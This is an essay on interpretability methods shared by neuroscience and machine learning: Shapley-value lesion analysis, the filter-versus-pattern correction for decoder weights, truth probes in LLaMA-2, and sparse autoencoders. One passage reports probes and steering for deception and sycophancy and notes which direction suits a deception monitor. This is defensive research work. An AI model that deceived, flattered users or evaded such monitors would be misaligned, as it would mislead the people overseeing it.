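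In *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008) measured how much single lesions miss, using a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes in which they could knock out any combination. Single knockouts missed at least a third of the genes that contributed significantly to growth. The missed genes were minor contributors, however, and the 101 genes that yeast cannot grow without accounted for about 95% of the total contribution. Single knockouts did much worse on narrower tasks, such as making one particular amino acid. Across 41 such tasks, they identified 148 contributing genes, while combined knockouts identified 341. Growth requires all the tasks together, so many genes are indispensable to it, whereas a single task can often be done in several ways. Backups that hide the effect of a single lesion are therefore likely to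 be a bigger problem when studying one narrow behaviour of a network than when measuring its overall performance.

### A player that froze

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single and combined lesions on an artificial network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. They evolved the network to be small, with 19 neurons. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human. They silenced each neuron and cut each connection, first separately and then in combinations drawn from 1,000 random orders.

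In the single lesions, silencing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections did almost no harm, yet cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network. The combined lesions ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron and that loop as its crucial connection. They also gave a large negative score to a connection from an input neuron labelled −4 to neuron 0, although cutting that connection alone had made no difference.

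Neuron 0 was the output for "no action". The input from neuron −4 excited it, and the loop inhibited it. Without the loop, neuron 0 became too active and exceeded the other outputs, so the player stopped acting. Cutting the input from −4 as well removed the excitation, and the player recovered. Silencing the whole neuron did no harm because it removed both the loop and the excitation. This is a Sprague effect in a network whose weights never changed, so the effect doesn't require healing or relearning.

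The single-lesion ranking, which Fakhar and Hilgetag call biased, correctly shows that silencing neuron 0 in the intact network is harmless. The Shapley value mostly measures a neuron's effect in networks that are already damaged. It gives every group size the same total weight, so with 19 neurons the intact network counts for only one nineteenth of a neuron's score. This makes sense for stroke patients, whose injuries may affect several pathways at once. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention*, for example, uses the method on 11 bundles of nerve fibres in patients who ignore one side of space. The method is less suited to finding out what the undamaged network does. Fakhar and Hilgetag used the scores to choose which two connections to examine, but they had to watch the activity of the neurons involved to explain the freezing.

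### The same formula in machine learning

Machine learning researchers first used Shapley values widely on a model's inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko began with the same redundancy problem, using the logical expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either 1 leaves the answer unchanged, so existing explanation methods, which hid one value at a time, gave each value a score of zero. With both values hidden, the chance that the expression is true is ¾. Their method divides the remaining ¼ equally, giving each value ⅛.

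*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made the approach popular under the name SHAP. Its players are the inputs to a model, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction. Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP averages the output over the values that the missing inputs might take, given the known ones. In practice it often assumes that the inputs are independent, which makes the average easier to calculate. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from the inputs, and that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions on such a sum. They also showed how to estimate all the Shapley values at once by weighted linear regression, which needed fewer runs of the model than sampling.

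They also tested SHAP against human judgement. In one test, a patient's sickness score was 5 with either a fever or a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. People had to divide the 2 points between the symptoms of a patient who had both. Their answers agreed with SHAP much better than with two rival methods. The Shapley value of each symptom is ½(5 − 0) + ½(2 − 5) = 1. This division is fair, but a doctor who saw only the two 1s could not tell that curing the cough would make the patient sicker. The problem is even worse for the alga network. In water with both nutrients, each gets a Shapley value of exactly 0 relative to clean water, because the 0.86 it adds alone cancels the 0.86 it subtracts when the other is present.

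In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. (A filter is a unit that responds to the same pattern anywhere in an image.) They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average value, then measured the accuracy of the remaining network. They sampled random orders of removal. To save time, they stopped following an order once the network was too damaged to work, and they concentrated on filters whose place in the top 100 was still in doubt.

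Removing the ten highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. The scores also helped repair a second network, which guessed gender from faces. Removing the filters that most harmed performance on a balanced set of faces raised its accuracy for black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. Shapley values worked better than removing filters one at a time for finding the filters that mattered to particular classes. That comparison somewhat favours Shapley values, because the test removed many filters together and Shapley values average over such removals.

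### Who credited the 2004 paper

Ghorbani and Zou's score uses the same formula and the same kind of experiment as the score Keinan and colleagues had used sixteen years earlier, in 2004. Ghorbani and Zou's 46 references include a paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko recommend the earlier work in the main text, but not the 2004 paper itself. Ghorbani and Zou trace Shapley values for neurons only to a 2018 paper on pruning small networks. They claim to be the first to compute the values efficiently for arbitrarily large models, and nothing in the earlier work contradicts this, since it dealt with 100 elements and theirs with 17,216. They also list the framework itself as a contribution, although it wasn't new.

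SHAP's ten references don't include the 2004 paper either. They do include a 2014 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who had cited Keinan and colleagues in earlier work but didn't in that paper. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge another precedent in a footnote, which says that while writing the paper they discovered an equivalent of their regression method in econometrics. The 2004 paper could be found, since another machine learning paper, *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), cites it.

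Both teams probably took the formula from game theory independently of the neuroscientists. It is hard to name a result that would have changed if they had known the 2004 paper. *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (2004), a companion paper on attention in cats, already included an analysis of interactions, which would have been the most useful thing for them to borrow. Ghorbani and Zou's list of critical filters doesn't show which filters can substitute for each other and which depend on each other.

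### Language models that compensate

Researchers who study language models usually test parts one at a time, often with activation patching. Suppose a model completes one sentence with "Paris" and a similar one with "Rome". The researcher copies the activation of one attention head (a part that moves information between words) from the Paris run into the Rome run and measures how far the answer shifts towards "Paris".

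The direction of copying matters when heads are redundant, like the units in the table above. If two heads each carry enough information to produce "Paris", copying either one into the Rome run may be enough to change the answer. But overwriting either one in the Paris run with its Rome activation may do nothing, because the other head still carries the information. A researcher who patches in both directions can therefore detect a backup that one direction would hide. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the input and measures the answer.

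Backups in language models can be harder to account for than two units doing the same job, because some parts change what they do when another part fails. In a 2024 study cited by Hu and colleagues, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed attention heads and found that later parts of the model partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied with the input. Because of this effect, called self-repair, the drop in performance after removing a head measures the head's contribution minus whatever the later parts made up for.

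Suppose, with invented numbers, that a main head contributes 1 to the answer, and that a backup contributes 0.7 if the main head is missing and nothing otherwise. Removing the main head lowers the output by only 0.3, although it produced the whole answer in the intact model. The Shapley values are 0.65 for the main head and 0.35 for the backup. This makes the backup visible, but also gives it about a third of the credit for an answer it had no part in. To measure what the main head did in the intact model, one would have to remove it while holding the backup at its normal activation, which is zero. The output then falls by the full 1.

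Hu and colleagues compare self-repair with a result in zebra finches that Otchy and colleagues published in 2015. Suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupted the birds' singing at once. After permanent lesions to the region, the singing got worse but then recovered. The region would have seemed essential for song if researchers had only silenced it, and dispensable if they had only examined birds long after a lesion. According to Hu and colleagues, sudden silencing upsets the circuits downstream, so part of the immediate damage to the song came from those circuits rather than from the loss of the region's own function.

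The comparison is a useful warning that the rest of a system reacts to damage, but the errors go in opposite directions. Silencing made the finch's song region look more important than it was, while self-repair makes an attention head look less important. The time scales also differ. A finch's brain can change after an injury, but a language model's weights are fixed while it processes a sentence, so any compensation must come from later parts responding to altered activations.

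Hu and colleagues also describe an experiment on mice that more closely matches self-repair. The mice had to remember through a short delay which movement to make, and a region on each side of the brain held the plan. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, apparently with help from the other side. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the delay ended. The recovery after silencing one side was too quick to need much relearning, and researchers had to silence both sides to find its source.

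Language models may also have a version of the finch problem. Setting a head's activation to zero can give later layers a combination of inputs that never occurred in training, and they may then fail for reasons unrelated to the head's function. Ghorbani and Zou instead replace a filter's output with its average, which reduces this risk because later layers receive a signal with its usual mean.

The nearest equivalent of a permanent lesion would be to remove a part and then retrain the model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did something similar with inputs in 2009, retraining the classifier for every subset of them, but later switched to leaving the model unchanged. Retraining shows whether a model can work without a part or input, but not whether the original model relied on it, since the retrained model may have learned another way to reach the same answer.

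## Reading a decoder's weights: a correction from brain imaging

Neuroscientists can rarely remove part of a human brain to see what it does, so they often train a decoder on recordings of brain activity, which have many channels. In electroencephalography (EEG), a channel is an electrode on the scalp, and in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), it is a small block of tissue whose blood supply the scanner tracks. A linear decoder multiplies each channel by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to guess, for example, whether someone is imagining moving their left or right hand. Many researchers assumed that the channels with the largest weights showed which parts of the brain were most involved in the task.

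Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013; published in *NeuroImage* in 2014) that a decoder's weights are not a reliable guide to which channels contain the signal. A channel can have a large weight without containing any of the signal, or a small weight despite containing a lot of it. They warned that a surgeon who relied on the weights might cut the wrong areas and miss the right ones.

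### A channel that cancels noise

Suppose channel 1 records a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 leaves the signal, so the best decoder has weights of 1 and −1. The weights are equally large, but only channel 1 contains the signal.

In a second example, the channel without the signal gets the larger weight. Channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages 0 in both. Random noise around these averages has a variance of 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2. The covariance is −0.30, so when noise pushes channel 1 up, it tends to push channel 2 down. Adding some of channel 2 to channel 1 therefore cancels part of the noise. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the best separation for data of this kind, gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. With weights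 of 1 and 2, the noise variance of the sum is 1.02 + 4 × (−0.30) + 4 × 0.15 = 0.42, less than half that of channel 1 alone, and the two conditions are still 3 apart.

| | Weight | Correlation with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Channel 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Decoder (channel 1 + 2 × channel 2) | | 0.92 |

The true correlation for channel 2 is zero, and the 0.04 is an accident of the sample.

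The same thing can happen with points in time. If a decoder compares brain activity before and after a stimulus, it may give both periods large weights, because the difference between them is informative. Someone reading the weights might conclude that the brain had responded before the stimulus arrived.

### Converting a filter into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues call the decoder's weights a filter, since they specify how to combine the channels to extract the signal. What the surgeon needs is the pattern, which specifies how strongly the signal appears in each channel, and with which sign. To get from one to the other, write the decoder's output as *ŝ* = **w**ᵀ**x**, where **x** is the list of measurements and **w** the filter. Then describe the measurements as the pattern **a** times that output, plus noise that is uncorrelated with it:

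**x** = **a***ŝ* + noise

Taking the covariance of both sides with *ŝ* gives Σ**w** on the left, where Σ is the matrix of the channels' variances and covariances, and **a** Var(*ŝ*) on the right. Therefore

**a** = Σ**w** / Var(*ŝ*)

Dividing by the variance changes only the length of the pattern, so the data covariance times the filter gives its direction. In the example, the gap between the conditions adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of channel 1, making it 3.27. The conversion gives 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67 for channel 1 and −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0 for channel 2. The pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal in channel 1 alone.

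The filter can stand in for the pattern if the channels are uncorrelated and vary equally, but brain recordings hardly ever meet that condition. Haufe and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating 64 channels with a signal in known places. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Regularisation, which many researchers hoped would make weights easier to interpret, raised the correlation to 0.76 when it penalised large weights during training and to 0.65 when it pushed most weights to zero. Converting the filters to patterns raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99 for all the decoders. Every filter also had large weights in a corner of the simulated grid that contained no signal, and these weights recurred so reliably that they would have passed a significance test.

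Nobody knows the true pattern in a real EEG recording, but researchers can check whether an estimated pattern is physically plausible, because electrical activity from one spot in the brain spreads through the head in a predictable way. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from the recording of a person resting with closed eyes. A single source in the brain accounted for each pattern with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correlations for the filters were at most 0.56.

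If researchers fit the decoder by least squares, the pattern is the covariance of each channel with the condition, which they could calculate one channel at a time without a decoder. Combining channels improves the prediction of the condition but adds no information to the map. The conversion is more useful when there are no labels to compare the channels with, as when an algorithm separates a recording into unknown sources.

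Haufe and colleagues credit earlier work on the formula by Lucas Parra and colleagues, who reached the same solution by regression in 2005, and by Aapo Hyvärinen and colleagues in a 2009 book. They also warn that if the decoder extracts the signal badly, leftover noise shows up in the pattern, and that if two brain processes usually occur together, the pattern for one will include channels that reflect only the other. A pattern also doesn't establish what causes what, a problem that Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) addressed in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*.

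Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argued that the warning was too strong because the examples behind it had unusually weak signals. They took recordings from electrodes inside a patient's skull, added artificial signals of varying strength to some channels, and trained two kinds of decoder. Channels without an added signal sometimes got high weights when the signal was weak, but not when it was strong, and in most cases they were unlikely to rank among the top ten. Weights can therefore be a fair guide, but Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda admit that researchers can't easily tell whether this holds for their own data.

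### Image classifiers

Machine learning researchers took up the correction within four years. In *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues applied it to saliency maps and other gradient methods. For a linear model, a saliency map shows the weights, which are the filter. In their example, which resembles the one with the heartbeat, the signal lies along (1, 0), a distraction lies along (1, 1), and the best weights are (1, −1). If the distraction changes direction, the weights must turn to stay at right angles to it, even though the signal hasn't moved.

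Kindermans and colleagues then treated each unit of the deep image classifier VGG16 as a small linear model and estimated its pattern. These patterns captured more of the information in the units' inputs than the weights did, which suggests that the weights do much of their work by cancelling distractions. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) combined this method with integrated gradients.

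The 2017 paper borrowed the idea from brain imaging and credited it, and the overlap in people shows how the idea moved between fields. Sven Dähne co-wrote both papers. Klaus-Robert Müller, whose work already linked chemistry and image recognition, co-wrote the 2017 paper, and Haufe and colleagues thank him for discussions.

Another author, Been Kim, also led the team that introduced concept activation vectors, directions in a network's activations that stand for something a person can name, such as a sticking plaster in a photograph of skin. The usual way to find one is to train a linear classifier and use its weights, which are the filter. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) used the pattern instead, citing Haufe and colleagues. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp, and took the resulting change in the network's activations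 as the concept's true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on three sets of images, the pattern was closer to the true direction, while the filter better separated images with the concept from those without it. The comparison somewhat favours the pattern, because the change in activations when a concept appears is very nearly the definition of a pattern.

### True and false statements

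The same problem arose in research on language models. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction in the activations of LLaMA-2 models that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The usual probe was a logistic regression. They pointed out that if the model represents another feature along a direction that isn't at right angles to the truth direction, the probe's weights will tilt away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that feature. This is the same argument that Haufe made about noise, applied to features in superposition.

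They proposed using the difference of means between true and false statements instead. To classify statements like those in the training data, they multiplied this vector by the inverse of the covariance matrix. This reverses Haufe's conversion, turning a pattern into a filter. They also proved that, for two bell-shaped groups with the same covariance, the resulting vector points in the same direction as the one logistic regression finds.

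They tested each direction by adding it to the model's activations while the model read a false statement, and subtracting it while the model read a true one. They measured how far the model's answer moved between "TRUE" and "FALSE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as actual true ones, or the reverse. They found the directions using statements about which country a city is in, with or without their negations, and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean.

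| Model and training statements | Logistic regression: false to true | true to false | Difference of means: false to true | true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights, cities | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion weights, cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 70 billion weights, cities | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 70 billion weights, cities and negations | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

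The difference of means did far better in the smaller model, but in the larger one logistic regression was slightly better at turning true into false. The way the vectors were scaled may explain part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark chose the length of each vector so that adding it would change the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For logistic regression, this gives the part of the difference of means that lies along the probe's weights, which is shorter than the full difference. The logistic regression vector therefore changed the model's activations by a smaller amount, as well as in a different direction.

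A strong effect also doesn't prove that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark calculated another difference of means from text that was neither true nor false, but ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. In the smaller model, this direction scored 0.70 at turning false into true, although it was a poor classifier of truth. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish test statements. Haufe and colleagues had warned that a pattern cannot separate processes that occur together.

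In *MURANO*, an August 2026 paper about software for running interpretability studies, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues repeated part of the experiment. Using the smaller model and the city statements with their negations, they got 0.88 and 0.98 for the difference of means, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97. They didn't rerun the logistic regression intervention, so the result confirms that the difference of means works but not that it works better than logistic regression.

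Results for other behaviours are more mixed. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared the two kinds of direction on a model with 8 billion weights. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detecting the behaviour in unfamiliar data, while the difference of means was better at shifting the model's yes-or-no judgement about whether a conversation contained it. On the same data, however, this steering hardly changed the text that the model wrote.

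For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, the order was reversed. A difference of means detected it best, and a form of logistic regression that learned which words to attend to shifted the judgement most. The sycophantic and honest replies in the data differed mainly in their last word. For steering, Bajwa and Poesio used a difference of means averaged over the whole reply, which diluted the contrast, and they did not try the version taken from the last word. The reversal may therefore be due more to the averaging than to the difference between filters and patterns.

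### From least squares to principal components

Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, brought Haufe's terms into this line of research in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026). They discuss the choice between a probe and a difference of means in an appendix.

They prove that the difference of means is the pattern, up to scale. If examples with the property are labelled +1 and an equal number without it are labelled −1, the covariance of an activation with the label is half the difference between its means in the two groups (with the property minus without). The least-squares pattern lists these covariances, one per unit, so it is half the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues give a similar proof, and Haufe and colleagues had already identified the pattern in their two-channel example as the difference between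 the class means.

Fel and colleagues also place both directions in a family that the statisticians Mervyn Stone and Rodney Brooks described in 1990 under the name continuum regression. Any direction **v** in the activations has two relevant properties: its squared correlation with the label, *R*²(**v**), and the variance of the activations along it, *V*(**v**). Continuum regression finds the direction of unit length that maximises

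*R*²(**v**) × *V*(**v**)^γ

where γ sets how much variance counts. At γ = 0 only correlation matters, and the result is the least-squares filter. At γ = 1 it is the difference of means. As γ grows without limit, the labels cease to matter and the direction becomes the first principal component, along which the data vary most. Haufe's two channels show the trade-off:

| Direction | γ | Squared correlation | Variance | Product |
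|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (1, 2) | 0 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Pattern (1, 0) | 1 | 0.69 | 3.27 | 2.25 |
| First principal component (1, −0.10) | ∞ | 0.68 | 3.30 | 2.23 |

The family also contains partial least squares, the standard regression method of chemometrics. Its first direction has the greatest covariance with the quantity to be predicted, which corresponds to γ = 1. When chemists use the method to tell two groups of samples apart without rescaling the measurements, that direction is the difference of means, so they were routinely calculating the vector that language model researchers prefer.

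Fel and colleagues tested the whole range of directions, from γ = 0 to γ = 3, on Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that show water birds and land birds against water or land. In the training photographs every bird has the matching background, so a classifier can succeed by recognising only the background. For each direction, they trained a classifier on the activations of an unchanged image model and penalised the classifier for relying on that direction, which stood for the background. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handles worst.

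Worst-group accuracy was lowest at the filter end, at about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a non-linear one. It then rose quickly, stayed level between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and fell as the direction approached the principal component. The non-linear classifier was 1.5 points more accurate near γ = 1.5 than at the difference of means, but Fel and colleagues prefer the difference of means because a simple formula gives it directly.

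The two-channel example shows why penalising the filter fails. Suppose only channel 1 reflects the background, and a classifier must not respond to changes along the filter (1, 2). A classifier with weights (2, −1) meets this constraint, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. But if a change in the background shifts channel 1 by 3, the classifier's output shifts by 6. If the classifier must instead not respond to changes along the pattern (1, 0), its weight on channel 1 has to be zero, so the background can't affect its output.

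The difference between filter and pattern also matters when erasing a property from the activations. Removing the filter direction leaves the combination 2 × channel 1 − channel 2, which still has a correlation of 0.79 with the condition, so a new probe would easily find it. Removing the pattern direction leaves only channel 2, which contains no information about the condition. Marks and Tegmark had also connected the difference of means with erasure, through a 2023 theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues. Belrose's method, LEACE, uses the filter to estimate how much of the property is present in each activation, then subtracts that amount along the pattern. In sparse autoencoders, the encoder acts as a set of filters and the decoder as a set of patterns.

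### The price of nine years

A monitor that only has to detect deception should use a filter, as long as its inputs resemble its training data, because the filter cancels noise, which makes detection more accurate. Researchers need the pattern if they want to change a property, erase it or find out which units express it.

Marks and Tegmark published nine years after *NeuroImage* printed the correction, and they cite nothing by Haufe, Parra, Kindermans or Pahde. They credit Kenneth Li and colleagues with the earlier use of a difference of means to change a model's answers, which Li's group had found in 2023 to work better than a probe's weights. Marks and Tegmark seem likely to have reached the correction independently, since their argument starts from superposition and their mathematics from a 1936 paper on discriminant analysis. Missing the earlier work did them little harm, because they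 found the remedy before they ran their interventions.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't cite Haufe either, comes closer to showing harm from omitting the correction. The study took a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B and looked for the sparse autoencoder features behind it. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the direction changed the model's true-or-false answer in 6.1% of cases. Removing 16 features chosen by taking into account how active they were changed it in 17.6%. Haufe's conversion would not have fixed the ranking by alignment, even though the result resembles the mistake of reading weights without considering how the data vary. The direction came from a regression of the activations on the truth labels, so it was already a pattern.

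In the same study, Tiwari and colleagues also trained logistic regression probes with different amounts of regularisation. All of them classified at least 98% of their training statements correctly, but the most heavily regularised probe shared only about four of its thirty most important features with the unregularised one. They concluded that the features such a probe relies on are not well defined, and left these probes out of their main experiments. Haufe and colleagues had reported that filters vary a great deal between recordings of the same person while patterns stay fairly stable, and had given a formula for converting filters into patterns. It is still unknown whether the patterns of these probes would have agreed, but anyone with the saved activations could find out by multiplying each probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations.

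## Sparse coding, from the visual cortex to language models

Sparse coding needs no labels, whereas a probe or a difference of means can find only a property that someone has already thought of and labelled. Given a large collection of data, the method looks for a set of basic patterns, called a dictionary, so that adding a few of them in the right amounts closely reproduces any one item. Neuroscientists developed it in the 1990s to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond as they do. Since 2023, AI researchers have used it to look for unknown features in language models, and they have largely credited the neuroscience work.

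### Edges from photographs

A simple cell in the primary visual cortex responds to an edge or bar at one place in the field of view, at one angle and of one width. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed that a brain would end up with such cells if it described natural scenes with as few active cells as possible. They treated each small piece of a photograph as a sum of dictionary patches φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient *a*ᵢ, and looked for patches and coefficients that make this quantity small:

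*E* = Σₚ [ *I*(*p*) − Σᵢ *a*ᵢφᵢ(*p*) ]² + λ Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ)

Here *I*(*p*) is the brightness of pixel *p*, so the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term penalizes active coefficients. *S* can be the absolute value of *a* or log(1 + *a*²), for example, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a sparser description.

Since neither the dictionary nor the coefficients are known, the algorithm alternates between learning one and learning the other. It first holds the dictionary fixed and adjusts the coefficients for each piece of photograph until *E* stops falling. Then it holds the coefficients fixed and shifts each dictionary patch slightly in the direction that reduces the remaining error. It also controls the brightness of the patches, because brighter patches with smaller coefficients would lower the penalty without making the description sparser.

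Olshausen and Field began with 192 random patches of 16 by 16 pixels and trained them on ten photographs of natural scenes. The patches turned into short stripes, each confined to one spot, with one angle and one width, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. In a companion paper, Olshausen and Field (1996) showed that the principal components of image patches don't resemble these receptive fields.

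The match is striking because nothing in the algorithm refers to the brain. The match shows that a sparse code for natural scenes would look like the visual cortex, but the cortex might have developed the same cells in another way. Later neuroscientists doubted that the cortex could run this algorithm, because it requires each synapse to have information about the receptive fields of many distant neurons.

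### More patterns than dimensions

In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) then considered dictionaries with more patterns than the data have dimensions. Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector (0.6, 0.8) then has several exact descriptions. It is 0.6 of the first direction plus 0.8 of the second, with coefficients that total 1.4, or it is 1 of the third. A penalty on the total favours using the third direction alone.

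The first direction overlaps with this vector, but its coefficient is zero because the third direction already accounts for the whole vector. A coefficient therefore depends on the other directions in the dictionary, and comparing the vector with one direction at a time isn't enough to calculate it. This is why Olshausen and Field's algorithm has to search for the coefficients.

### The sparse autoencoder, line by line

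Two groups applied the idea to language models in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual stream, a running total of vectors that each layer reads from and adds to. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer model at Anthropic. They took the activations of the 512 neurons in its MLP, the part of a language model that most resembles the small networks chemists used. For an activation vector **x**, their autoencoder calculates

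**x̄** = **x** − **b**_d

**f** = ReLU(*W*_e **x̄** + **b**_e)

**x̂** = *W*_d **f** + **b**_d

and training makes the following loss small, on average over the data:

*L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ|

The first line subtracts a constant vector, so that the dictionary only has to describe departures from it. The second line, the encoder, multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, adds a bias for each feature and sets negative values to zero, which gives a list **f** of feature activations. The third line, the decoder, multiplies each dictionary direction, a column of *W*_d, by its feature activation, then sums the results and adds back the constant to give the reconstruction **x̂**. The loss is Olshausen and Field's objective in different notation. The columns of *W*_d have unit length for the same reason that Olshausen and Field controlled the size of their patches.

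| | Olshausen and Field (1996) | Bricken and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Pieces of ten photographs | 8 billion activation vectors |
| Dictionary | 192 patches for 256 pixels | 4,096 directions for 512 neurons |
| Coefficients | Positive or negative | Zero or positive |
| How to find them | A search for each piece | One pass through the encoder |

Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic search methods before choosing a single-pass encoder, which could handle billions of examples. They also worried that a search might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself could not extract from its activations. Because a language model's own layers work in a single pass, an encoder of similar power seemed a better guide to which features the model could use.

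The features included ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Three features responded to different kinds of base64 text. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third, which the team didn't understand at first, responded to strings that decode into readable text. A probe could have found this distinction, but only if somebody had thought to look for it.

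### What a single pass loses

In the two-unit example, no encoder of this kind can do what the search does. The third direction is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so a unit's total for the third, before the bias is added, is the same mixture of its totals for the first two. For the unit to stay inactive for the first two directions at any strength, those totals and the bias must all be zero or negative. The unit then stays inactive for the third direction as well.

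Training can only find a compromise, such as weights of 2.5 and 2.5 with a bias of −2.5. The unit then gives 1 for the third direction and 0 for the other two, if each has a strength of exactly 1. But it misses the third direction at half strength and wrongly responds to the first at double strength. Charles O'Neill and colleagues proved in 2024 that such encoders fail to recover some sparse codes that a search can find. They also found that more elaborate encoders recovered sparse codes better with slightly more computation.

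To measure the procedure's total damage, Bricken and colleagues ran the language model with **x̂** in place of **x**. The model kept 79% of the benefit it got from its MLP layer, where setting the layer to zero counts as no benefit. With 131,072 features and a weaker penalty, it kept 94.5%. Setting a layer to zero can be unusually destructive, so these percentages may overstate how well the method works. Cunningham and colleagues reported the raw change in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. For one layer of a small model called Pythia-70M, it rose from 25 to 40. These losses combine the encoder's errors with those due to the sparsity penalty and the limited dictionary, so they don't isolate the error from the encoder's single pass.

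In the terms that Haufe and colleagues used for brain imaging, the encoder holds filters and the decoder holds patterns, so a feature's encoder and decoder directions should usually differ. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for both, partly because they expected the directions that detect and define a feature to be the same or very similar. With MLP activations this reduced performance somewhat, and they kept more working features when they let the two differ. Bricken and colleagues used separate weights and found that the encoder directions for the three base64 features tilted away from one another, which reduced confusion between the features. When Neel Nanda replicated their work, the median cosine similarity between a feature's two directions was only 0.5, where 1 would mean they were identical. Nanda explained the difference much as Haufe and colleagues had ten years before,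 and their work would have been a reason not to share the weights.

### What the 2023 papers credit

Cunningham and colleagues call their task equivalent to sparse dictionary learning, citing Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper, and mention that similar methods have been used on neurons in the visual cortex. One of the closest precedents for their work is a 2021 study by Zeyu Yun and colleagues, co-authored by Olshausen, which applied dictionary learning to a language model. Bricken and colleagues describe their encoder as an approximation to more powerful sparse coding algorithms. They also list theories of neural coding among the related subjects and thank Olshausen for comments on the draft.

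Separately, several groups had already applied sparse coding to word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, and one of them had used a sparse autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues cite this work too. The 2023 papers applied the method at a larger scale and added a great deal of evidence about what the features respond to.

### One cell or many

Sparse autoencoders would be unnecessary if each neuron represented one thing, and neuroscientists had been arguing for half a century about whether neurons do. In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, in which a perception corresponds to the activity of a few cells out of a very large number, each representing something about as complex as what a word describes. Barlow also held that the senses represent the world as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons, which is close to the objective that Olshausen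 and Field later wrote down.

The alternative is a distributed code, in which a pattern of activity across many cells represents each object. Simon Thorpe explained in 1989 how such a code can represent more things than it has units. Three on-off units can represent three objects if each unit stands for one, but they have eight possible patterns. The drawback is confusion when several objects appear together. If the patterns for a cup, a key and a coin are 110, 011 and 101, any two of them switch on all three units, so there is no way to tell which pair is present.

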